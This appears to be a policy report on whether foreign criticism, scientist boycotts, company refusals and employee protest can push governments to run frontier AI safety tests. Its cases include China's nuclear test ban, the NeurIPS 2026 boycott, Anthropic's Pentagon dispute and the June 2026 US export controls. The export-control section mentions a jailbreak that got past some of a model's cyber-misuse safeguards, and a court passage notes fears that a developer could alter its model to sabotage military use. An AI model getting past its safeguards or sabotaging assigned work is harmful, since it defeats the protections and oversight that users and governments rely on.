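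Johnston's evidence also has limits. Olson (2012), reviewing Johnston's book in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that the interviews were anonymous, that they took place between 1996 and 2001, and that Chinese security policy is highly secretive. Officials may have preferred to tell a foreign professor that China wanted to be well thought of than that it had finished the tests it needed. Olson also mentions counterexamples, including China's refusal to sign the 1997 treaty banning landmines. But the United States and Russia also refused, so China wasn't isolated among the great powers, and it had long land borders to defend.

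Security interests explain why China could accept signing the nuclear test ban treaty, but they explain less well why it kept testing until eight weeks before it signed, or why it overruled its own scientists. Concern for its image probably led China to sign once the military disadvantage had become tolerable. If so, criticizing a government for skipping an AI test is most likely to work when running the test would require the government to give up little.

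### The "responsible great power"

From the late 1990s Chinese officials and scholars increasingly described their country as a "responsible great power" (official translators now prefer "responsible major country"). They pointed, for example, to Beijing's refusal to devalue its currency during the Asian financial crisis, when a devaluation would have hurt its neighbours' exports. Foreigners use similar language to make demands. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, then the American deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder", meaning that it should help maintain the international system that had made it rich.

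The phrase is useful to critics because a government that claims to be responsible has invited others to judge it. But the phrase doesn't specify what the government is responsible for. Zoellick had in mind matters such as nuclear proliferation and trade rules, while Beijing tends to stress stability, development and respect for sovereignty. A Chinese government that exempted a developer from a safety test could still call itself responsible for sharing cheap AI models with poor countries.

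A government can also look responsible without giving up much. In August 1995 members of the Asian security forum agreed to encourage one another to publish statements of their defence policy. China published a paper on arms control three months later. Gill and Medeiros found little in it that wasn't already public, but thought it a meaningful gesture. China also reported its arms imports and exports to a UN register for several years, then stopped in protest when the United States listed its sales to Taiwan. China was willing to be more open to improve its image, but not if that seemed to concede anything about Taiwan.

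### What criticism does to onlookers' opinions

A state loses status only if third parties lower their opinion of it. Most research on shaming is about the country being criticised, but Bassan-Nygate's *Champions and Pariahs* tests how shaming affects third parties. In a survey experiment, Americans read about one foreign country criticising another over human rights. The criticism damaged the target's reputation, improved the critic's, and slightly strengthened support for the norm in question. The size of these effects depended on US relations with the two countries.

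The damage to the target is the effect a theory of status requires, but the benefit to the critic complicates the theory because it gives governments a reason to criticise whether or not they expect the target to change. Other experiments found that Americans also thought better of their own government for criticising a foreign one, even an ally, and became modestly more tolerant of possible human rights violations at home. A foreign minister who denounced an untested American model might gain credit abroad and make it easier to excuse a developer in the minister's own country.

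The bystanders Bassan-Nygate surveyed were also ordinary people in one country, whereas status, as Renshon defines it, depends on what governments think other governments think. If ties between countries affect the result in the same way elsewhere, criticizing a country for skipping an AI test will damage its reputation least among its friends, whose good opinion it probably values most.

### States that reject the stigma or wear it as a badge

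Critics may go beyond a single complaint and try to mark a country as abnormal. *Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) adapts the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on stigma to states. A stigma begins with a label and a stereotype, but is complete only when others separate themselves from the labelled state and treat it worse. Adler-Nissen describes three ways that stigmatized states respond.

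West Germany accepted the stigma of Nazism. It sought the approval of the countries that had condemned it, tied itself to Western institutions, and from the 1980s built memorials and argued publicly about its guilt. In 2007, when Poland's prime minister invoked the war dead in a dispute over EU votes, other members rebuked Poland for living in the past. They now saw Germany as the normal country in the dispute, though its leaders still had to behave better than others to keep that standing.

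Austria rejected the stigma but accepted the democratic standard behind it. In 2000 Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party joined its government, and the other 14 EU members froze bilateral contacts. They dropped the usual group photograph at a summit because some leaders didn't want to stand next to the Austrian chancellor. Austria insisted that it shared Europe's democratic values and that its voters could choose their own government. Smaller states such as Denmark began to sympathise. Three experts found that the measures were strengthening Haider's party and advised the 14 to lift them. The 14 did so after seven months, and the chancellor called it a great triumph.

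Cuba treated the stigma as a source of pride. In 2004, American diplomats in Havana put up Christmas lights that included the number 75, for the dissidents Cuba had jailed. Cuba responded with billboards showing American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners. Many Latin American governments admired Cuba for standing up to Washington. When the UN General Assembly condemned the American embargo by 187 votes to 3 in 2009, the United States looked like the outcast.

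Adler-Nissen expects a state to accept a stigma if it shares the norm and recognises the critics' moral authority. It can defy them more easily if it has wealth, power or allies. She chose the three countries to illustrate the responses, so they don't show how common each response is. Cuba's defiance depended on Soviet and later Venezuelan support, and admiration abroad didn't spare Cubans the embargo. The United States and China have far more resources than Cuba. They also agree with their critics about AI much less than West Germany agreed with its critics about Nazism, so both seem more likely to defy a stigma than accept one.

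### Refusing to sign in Paris

The United States and Britain risked other states' disapproval in February 2025 by refusing to endorse a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed it at an AI summit that France hosted in Paris.

Britain behaved rather like Austria. A spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text but found it too vague about global governance and inadequate on national security. The United States came closer to treating criticism as a badge of honor. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

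There is little sign that Britain or the United States lost anything. Campaigners said that Britain had damaged its credibility on AI safety, but ten months later its institute became coordinator of the international testing network. In September 2025 American technology companies announced tens of billions of pounds of investment in Britain. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Vance's speech set up a confrontational relationship with the EU, but the EU joined an American-led AI group the following year. In February 2026 the United States endorsed the non-binding declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi.

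Refusing the Paris statement was a weak test of whether status matters, though. Neither government broke a promise or refused alone. Many people who worry about frontier AI thought the statement said too little about the gravest risks, so they had little reason to condemn anyone for rejecting it. A government would be more exposed to criticism if it had promised a safety test and then was the only one to skip it.

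### Two rival groups

China and the United States have since built groups of their own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a Pacific summit where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, probably headquartered in Shanghai. At the same conference, China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation covering computing, open ecosystems and security, along with examples of AI projects from more than 20 countries.

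In Larson and Shevchenko's terms, China is competing with the United States over technology while trying to excel at sharing it. The 29 governments that joined its organization can therefore embarrass it more than Washington can. But if they care more about capacity-building than safety, as governments did in the UN consultations, they would mind more if China failed to deliver computing power it had offered than if it skipped a safety test.

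The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its June 2026 summit, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Members gain a place in the American supply chain, and the group's stated purpose has little to do with careful testing of AI models.

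Axios points out that European governments joined Pax Silica even while Washington was restricting their access to the most powerful American models. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to take part in the initiative, use American technology where they could, and build around the rest. They evidently resented the restrictions, but they responded by reducing their dependence on the United States rather than shunning it.

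### What earns standing in AI

AI capability currently brings the most attention. According to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Other governments have to deal with both countries whatever they think of their conduct. France even hosted a working lunch for the heads of AI companies and the G7 leaders in June 2026.

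Sharing access also brings influence, particularly with countries that can't build frontier models. But access can be withdrawn, and the countries that rely on it know this. An Emirati minister told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls on the technology instead of having controls imposed on them.

Governments have gained much less standing from restraint. Britain gained some by hosting the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, but it did not give up any model of its own. Restraint impresses people only when a country could have done otherwise, which is why China's signature on the nuclear test ban mattered more than that of a country without nuclear weapons. Few countries could gain standing this way over AI, because few have a frontier model to hold back.

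The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, also compare themselves mainly with each other. In 1996 China stood alone in testing nuclear weapons because four other nuclear powers had stopped. If either country skips an AI safety test today, it can point to the other. Tests by Britain, France, Canada and South Korea would make the two look worse only if either counted those countries as its peers. An agreement between the United States and China to test every frontier model would make skipping a test embarrassing in front of a peer, but it would also give each an excuse to stop as soon as it suspected the other of cheating.

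The members of the two groups could strengthen the incentive for restraint without waiting for such an agreement. Washington and Beijing both want other countries to adopt their AI systems. Those countries could ask for a published safety test of any model before their ministries or hospitals use it. A leading power that skipped the test would find it harder to present its technology as a gift to its partners.

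## AI researchers, technology firms and skilled workers

Few people can build a frontier model, and a government that wants to lead in AI needs them. They understand what safety tests are for and can often tell a careful test from a superficial one. Many will know someone responsible for running these tests, so they may hear that one was skipped before any foreign government objects.

Researchers and firms can refuse to cooperate, for example by declining to review a country's scientific papers or sell its army a model. They can leave for another employer or country. They can also speak out with authority, as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton did after leaving Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Speaking out harms a government only if others, such as voters or ministers, listen, while refusing or leaving directly deprives it of skills or technology.

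AI researchers would probably disapprove of a skipped test. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. A strong majority wanted safety research to have higher priority, and most trusted scientific and international organisations more than national militaries. The survey is several years old, though.

### The boycott over Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky

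Scientists have acted together before against a government that broke an international promise. The physicist Yuri Orlov had founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether the Soviet Union was keeping its human rights commitments under the Helsinki Final Act. In 1978 Soviet courts gave long sentences to Orlov and to Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist. In response, physicists in Berkeley, California, founded an organisation called SOS and asked colleagues to stop cooperating with the Soviet Union until both men were free.

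More than 2,400 American scientists signed, including 13 Nobel laureates. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, the signatories included 40 per cent of Berkeley's physics and mathematics departments and a quarter of the faculty at the California Institute of Technology. Most promised to withhold all personal cooperation. Others kept the option of taking part in existing exchange programmes but refused to attend conferences in the Soviet Union, and said they would campaign against sending it advanced technology.

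In *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights*, Sessler (1995) recalls that he and the other founders hesitated because a boycott went so strongly against scientific tradition. They went ahead because they thought the Soviet Union needed foreign cooperation to do first-rate science. Within weeks they received a smuggled letter of thanks from Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, denounced them.

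In January 1980 the Soviet government banished Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. SOS added his name to its campaign and recruited abroad, eventually reaching about 8,000 scientists in 44 countries. Members tried to have conferences moved out of the Soviet Union and picketed visiting Soviet scientists who had attacked Sakharov. When Moscow refused to let his wife, Elena Bonner, travel west for medical treatment in 1984, 55 Western scientists offered to stay in the Soviet Union as a guarantee that she would return.

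All three men were free by the end of 1986, eight years after the first pledges. It is hard to say how much the boycott contributed. Shcharansky and Orlov left in exchanges that the American government negotiated. Mikhail Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow that December, but he had many reasons to want better relations with the West. The Hoover Institution's *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records* credits American diplomacy and SOS, among others, but the chairman of SOS helped revise that account.

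Soviet leaders certainly noticed the boycott. According to the Hoover Institution's account, the Party's Central Committee Secretariat, whose members included Gorbachev, commissioned the *Pravda* article. But the leaders still banished Sakharov less than two years later, knowing how foreign scientists would react. They also never lost all contact with American science. The two countries' national academies were still exchanging visitors in November 1983, when Soviet officials expelled the American physicist Norman Zabusky, apparently to stop him lecturing to scientists who had been refused permission to emigrate. It was the first such expulsion in 25 years of exchanges, according to AIP's *Soviets expel Zabusky before lecture to 'refusenik' scientists*.

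The Soviet government could meet the campaign's demand by releasing three people, and anyone could check whether it had done so. A demand to run a particular AI test would be just as clear. But Soviet scientists needed contact with a richer scientific community abroad, whereas anyone who boycotted the United States over AI would be cut off from the country with most of the world's computing power. The boycotters might well lose more than the United States did.

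### NeurIPS in March 2026

Chinese researchers showed in 2026 that a boycott can work within days. A foundation based in California runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious AI conferences. American sanctions forbid the foundation to provide services such as peer review to people and organisations on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which is often used against drug traffickers and militants.

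On Monday 23 March, NeurIPS said in its newly published handbook for authors that it could not accept papers from sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the Treasury's list, including Huawei and other large Chinese technology companies. Wang puts the number of Chinese organisations affected at more than 800 in *中国学术界的这次集体发声意义深远*, an opinion article in the *Global Times*.

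On Wednesday 25 March, the China Computer Federation asked all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues (Zhan 2026, *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*).

By Thursday 26 March, individual researchers were also refusing roles at the conference. Two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had declined senior roles, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, announced that she would not review papers that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

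On Friday 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest scientific body, stopped funding travel to NeurIPS. Its *Statement* (2026) added that scientists applying for the association's grants could no longer list papers from that year's conference among their main achievements. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, says NeurIPS reversed its policy soon afterwards, on the same day. The organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, and said the ban applied only to the Treasury's narrower list.

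The apology did not end the boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology kept its policy, and Chinese scientific bodies began asking the organisers of domestic conferences how their events could compete better. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because submitting might look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Others stayed involved, and in late November the conference website still listed organisers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

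### Why the conference gave way

NeurIPS needed the Chinese researchers who were boycotting it. By 2025, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. The conference would also have struggled to find enough reviewers without Chinese researchers.

The foundation could easily drop the wider ban because American law had never required it. The US government didn't change any sanctions and lost nothing from the boycott. If the law had required the ban, the foundation would have had to choose between losing its Chinese contributors and risking prosecution, and it would almost certainly have kept the ban.

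A similar dispute in 2019 ended the same way. That May the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on a trade blacklist. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional association that publishes many scientific journals, then stopped Huawei employees from reviewing unpublished papers. Synced (2019) reports that prominent Chinese academics resigned from its editorial boards, the China Computer Federation broke off communication, and ten Chinese academic bodies protested jointly. Huawei stayed on the blacklist, but the IEEE lifted its restriction on 2 June after the US government told it that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post.

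| | SOS | IEEE | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1978 | 2019 | 2026 |
| Main organisers | Individual scientists | Chinese academics and scientific bodies | Chinese scientific bodies |
| Who had to give way | Soviet government | A professional association | A conference |
| What it had to do | Free three dissidents | Let Huawei staff review papers | Drop a ban wider than the law required |
| Time taken | Eight years | 11 days | 4 days |

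The US government has occasionally changed a rule of this kind. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, such as Iran and Cuba. But the government gave up little by allowing copy-editing, so the case is a poor guide to what a government would do if researchers asked it to delay its leading developer's next model.

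Anger was also only part of the reason researchers joined the Chinese boycotts. The China Association for Science and Technology answers to the Communist Party and controls grants and recognition that scientists need. Some people surely joined because they objected to the ban, as Tan did from Singapore, while others feared for their careers. The size of the boycott therefore isn't a measure of how many would have acted on their own.

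Bodies like these can organise a large boycott quickly, but they are very unlikely to organise one against their own government. If China skipped a promised AI test, they would probably stay silent. If the United States skipped one, they might ask Chinese scientists to stay away from American conferences, but American officials could dismiss this as pressure from a rival state. SOS organised more slowly, but its members chose to join, and many of them lived in countries whose governments also wanted the prisoners released.

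### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can withhold technology, which governments want more than conference papers. Anthropic, an American company, sold its Claude models to the Pentagon under contracts that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February to accept such terms within three days, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

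On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", meaning it could endanger the department's systems. Three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The think tank CEPA says no American company had received this label before.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would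 alter Claude to stop it performing military work. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at contract terms that a company states openly.

Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full appeals court to rehear the case, but by 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. If the ruling stands, other companies will have more to fear from setting limits. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority made a supplier's motives irrelevant, so a supplier that honestly enforces its contract could receive the same label as a foreign spy.

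President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into a general policy on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system their personnel depend on. The agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, as far as the law allows. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that observers largely see the policy as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. That month the government also restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, citing a different concern.

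The government had more power than Anthropic in their dispute because it was a customer and could also exclude the company from other contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic did have some power. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and the June memorandum lets agencies keep an offending supplier for up to a year if national security requires it. These exceptions suggest that some models are hard to replace. But the memorandum also tells agencies to buy from several developers, which will make each one easier to replace.

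Suppose, with invented figures, that four firms sell the government equally good models, that unrestricted use is worth 20 units to the government, and that it loses 3 units replacing each firm that refuses. If three firms refuse, the government loses 9 units but gains 20, so it still does better to insist on unrestricted use, and the fourth firm gets all the business. The government has to back down only if the fourth firm also refuses, because it would then have no frontier model. Each firm has a strong reason to give in when the others refuse, and competition law may stop them from agreeing to refuse together.

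OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the company may not have conceded everything Anthropic had refused. Even so, the Pentagon could get a frontier model from another company.

Anthropic was also defending limits on the use of its own product, not punishing the government for breaking a promise to other countries. A developer has much less reason to refuse to sell to a government that has excused a competitor from a safety test, and is more likely to ask for the same exemption.

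### Employees who object

Employees can sometimes stop a company from taking a contract its executives want. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons work.

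OpenAI's staff were even more effective in November 2023, after the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and the threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. The employees also had a financial reason to act, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Employees who objected to a skipped safety test would instead be putting their shares at risk.

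Employees can cooperate across companies when their employers can't. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If most of the engineers at every leading developer were willing to stop work, the government could no longer replace one supplier with another. Signing a letter takes far less commitment than stopping work, and the Pentagon did not withdraw its demand.

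A protest by a few people might matter more if a developer skipped a test, because its safety staff would know what the test should have covered and what earlier checks had found. If several of them resigned and explained why, foreign governments and journalists would have evidence they couldn't easily get otherwise. Confidentiality agreements and the risk of prosecution over classified work would limit what the staff could reveal.

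### Where AI researchers train, work and move

A country that depends on foreign researchers has more to lose if they leave. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 per cent of researchers whose papers were accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Over the same period, the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. At American institutions, researchers with first degrees from China slightly outnumbered those with first degrees from the United States.

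More recent figures suggest that China has continued to catch up. Scott Delman, who directs publishing at the Association for Computing Machinery, told The Wire China that authors based in China led 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles the association published in 2025. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research between China and the United States had peaked in 2019. These figures measure different things, and publications are weak evidence of the secret work that goes into frontier models.

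Government policy affects where researchers go. Scientists interviewed by The Wire China pointed to visa restrictions and the China Initiative. The first Trump administration began the initiative to counter economic espionage, but it ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. A computer science professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born scientist in London, told The Transmitter that he had never attended the AI conference NeurIPS, partly because American visas were so hard to get.

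But these researchers were reacting to how a government treated people like them, and they might react much less to a government that welcomed them but oversaw AI badly. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which used the same survey of 524 researchers as the study of their ethical views, asked what influenced their decisions about moving abroad. They most often cited professional opportunities, followed by lifestyle and culture, and then the political climate. Immigration policy mattered to just under half. The political climate could include a country's handling of AI, but also its elections or its treatment of foreigners.

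A researcher who did want to leave over a skipped test would also need a better place to go. Moving from San Francisco to Beijing would not guarantee stricter testing. Britain or Canada might offer a more cautious government, but fewer jobs on frontier models and less computing power. The work that makes these researchers valuable to a government is concentrated in the countries they would leave.

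Researchers could measure how much AI specialists care about a government's record on testing by asking them to choose between hypothetical jobs that differ in pay, visa terms, computing power and that record. If many accepted lower pay to work under a more careful government, ministers in less careful ones would have reason to worry about losing them. Their skills would also matter, since a country can lose a hundred ordinary engineers more easily than five people who know how to train its best model.

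In the simple model of the skipped test, AI researchers had a 0.1 chance of acting and contributed 1.8 of the 8.8 units that the government expected to lose if voters heard nothing. With the other figures unchanged, that chance would have to rise to just over one in six for running the test to become the government's better choice. The increase looks small, but the model may understate it because it counts a loss the same whenever it arrives. Ministers would benefit from an early launch at once, while researchers who move abroad may harm their old country most years later, under a different government.

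## A test case: the June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 foreign leaders complained loudly about a US government order on Anthropic's models, and less than three weeks later the government reversed it. This is the closest we have so far to a real test of whether foreign criticism can change how a leading state acts on frontier AI.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive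 mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June in a call with White House officials about another subject, and that they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone.

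The government's stated reason was national security. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak had turned up only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Officials may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. In Axios' *Scoop*, an unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

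On 26 June Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable was back online the next day.

### Allied governments

Britain spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a single supplier. President Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting the G7 summit in Évian, called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026) and warned that "we won't buy any models" if someone can switch them off overnight (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026). Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that several delegates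 also talked to Lutnick about a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

These governments could refuse to buy American AI, but they had few alternatives. Europe's only frontier developer, Mistral, had weaker models than its American rivals (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* that no other country was close enough to the US in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

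The allies withheld almost nothing that June. Macron promised more money for French AI, but the EU joined Pax Silica while the controls were in force. In Downs and Jones's terms, the allies were responding to lost trust rather than trying to punish the United States. A French rival to Fable might eventually win sales from American companies, but it would take years to build, and Trump will probably have left office by then.

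The European Commission complained more mildly. New Space Economy (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said contingency measures should not discriminate against partners and that the decision showed why Europe needed more control over its technology. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told G7 leaders at their lunch that both sides would benefit if Europe used the best models. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that she also praised American steps to make AI companies act responsibly.

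The Commission could try to steer public contracts towards European suppliers. It had proposed this on 3 June, nine days before the order, but the plan would place a strong European requirement on only about a tenth of cloud contracts. The Commission also had a reason to be polite, because on 1 July it was still trying to regain access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later.

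Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, went further and asked EU governments to explore bringing Anthropic itself to Europe, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Losing a leading developer would hurt the United States far more than losing some European customers. But Pröll didn't specify whether he meant a subsidiary or something looser, and he expected scepticism.

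### Customers who could leave

Business customers had a better alternative than governments did, at least for routine work. They could download Chinese models and run them on their own machines, where the US government couldn't easily block access. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in the last week of June on OpenRouter, a service that lets users switch between models. It attributes the rise in use partly to the order.

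Price probably matters more. Quartz (2026) reports that American companies had sent over 30 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, four months before the order. An analyst at OpenRouter put the Chinese models' prices at 60 to 90 per cent below those of the top American ones. Fortune (2026) also cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic's share of the business market rose after the order, by 1.1 points in July to 43.5 per cent, more than any competitor's.

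None of these figures counts foreign customers separately, so it is unclear how many foreign companies switched, though they had the most reason to leave because the order was aimed at them. Those that did switch would have hurt Anthropic first, and would have hurt the American government only if officials cared about Anthropic's sales.

At least one customer put pressure on the government directly by suing to overturn the order. The customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, argued that the order exceeded the government's powers. The argument was serious because the Commerce Department had previously told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

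### American experts and Anthropic itself

In an open letter, cybersecurity specialists complained that the order had taken the best tools away from people who defend computer systems. The letter had nearly 80 signatures when Bracy described it in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and DW later reported more than 170.

Policy experts had nothing to withhold, but they could point out that the order contradicted the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* that the order showed the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision-makers. Applications to the programme were due on 30 June, the day the controls ended, though that may be a coincidence.

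Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance and foreign customers began looking for alternatives to American technology. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls annoying White House colleagues by raising the commercial damage in discussions that were entirely about national security. They eventually recognized the damage, and in 2014 the Obama administration added safeguards for foreigners. His account suggests that customers abroad can influence American policy, but that it may take months and require an official who keeps raising the issue.

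Anthropic obeyed the order while disputing the reasons for it, and sent engineers to Washington within two days. It could have refused to cooperate or gone to court, as it did over the Pentagon's supply chain designation. But a long fight would have been expensive, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and the government had just shown that it could shut down Anthropic's best products.

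### Why Washington lifted the controls

Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

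Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the negotiations. A US official said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate, and that agency heads gradually approved later ones. The article mentions an international backlash but doesn't suggest it influenced the decision.

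The technical explanation therefore has good support. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. But it also says that every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the fix removed very little danger, and officials must have wanted something else as well. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, though the cybersecurity experts who signed the open letter agreed with the company.

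Besides the fix, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a truce and suggests that the planned share sale gave the company a reason to please the administration. In September, Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). The fix and the promises were part of the same settlement, so it is hard to say which mattered more, but together they explain most of what happened.

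Pressure from American businesses may have sped up the return of access. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were the first to regain Mythos. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, the head of a cybersecurity company argues that it was too risky for the government to restrict the models for long while China was catching up. That is plausible, but it is an outsider's opinion.

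The case that foreign criticism helped end the controls depends mostly on timing. Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress within weeks, and the controls ended 13 days later. Lutnick had heard the complaints in person. But officials had suggested from the start that the controls might be brief. One told Axios on the first day that the government's own defences might be ready within weeks, and another told the *Financial Times* that a fix could end the dispute. The controls might well have ended in June without any foreign criticism.

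The way the government eased the controls also suggests that foreign critics had little influence. Britain got no exemption, American organisations regained access to Mythos first, and foreign ones were still waiting for it after the controls ended. Foreigners regained access to Fable at the same time as Americans, but Anthropic couldn't have excluded them without checking every user's nationality.

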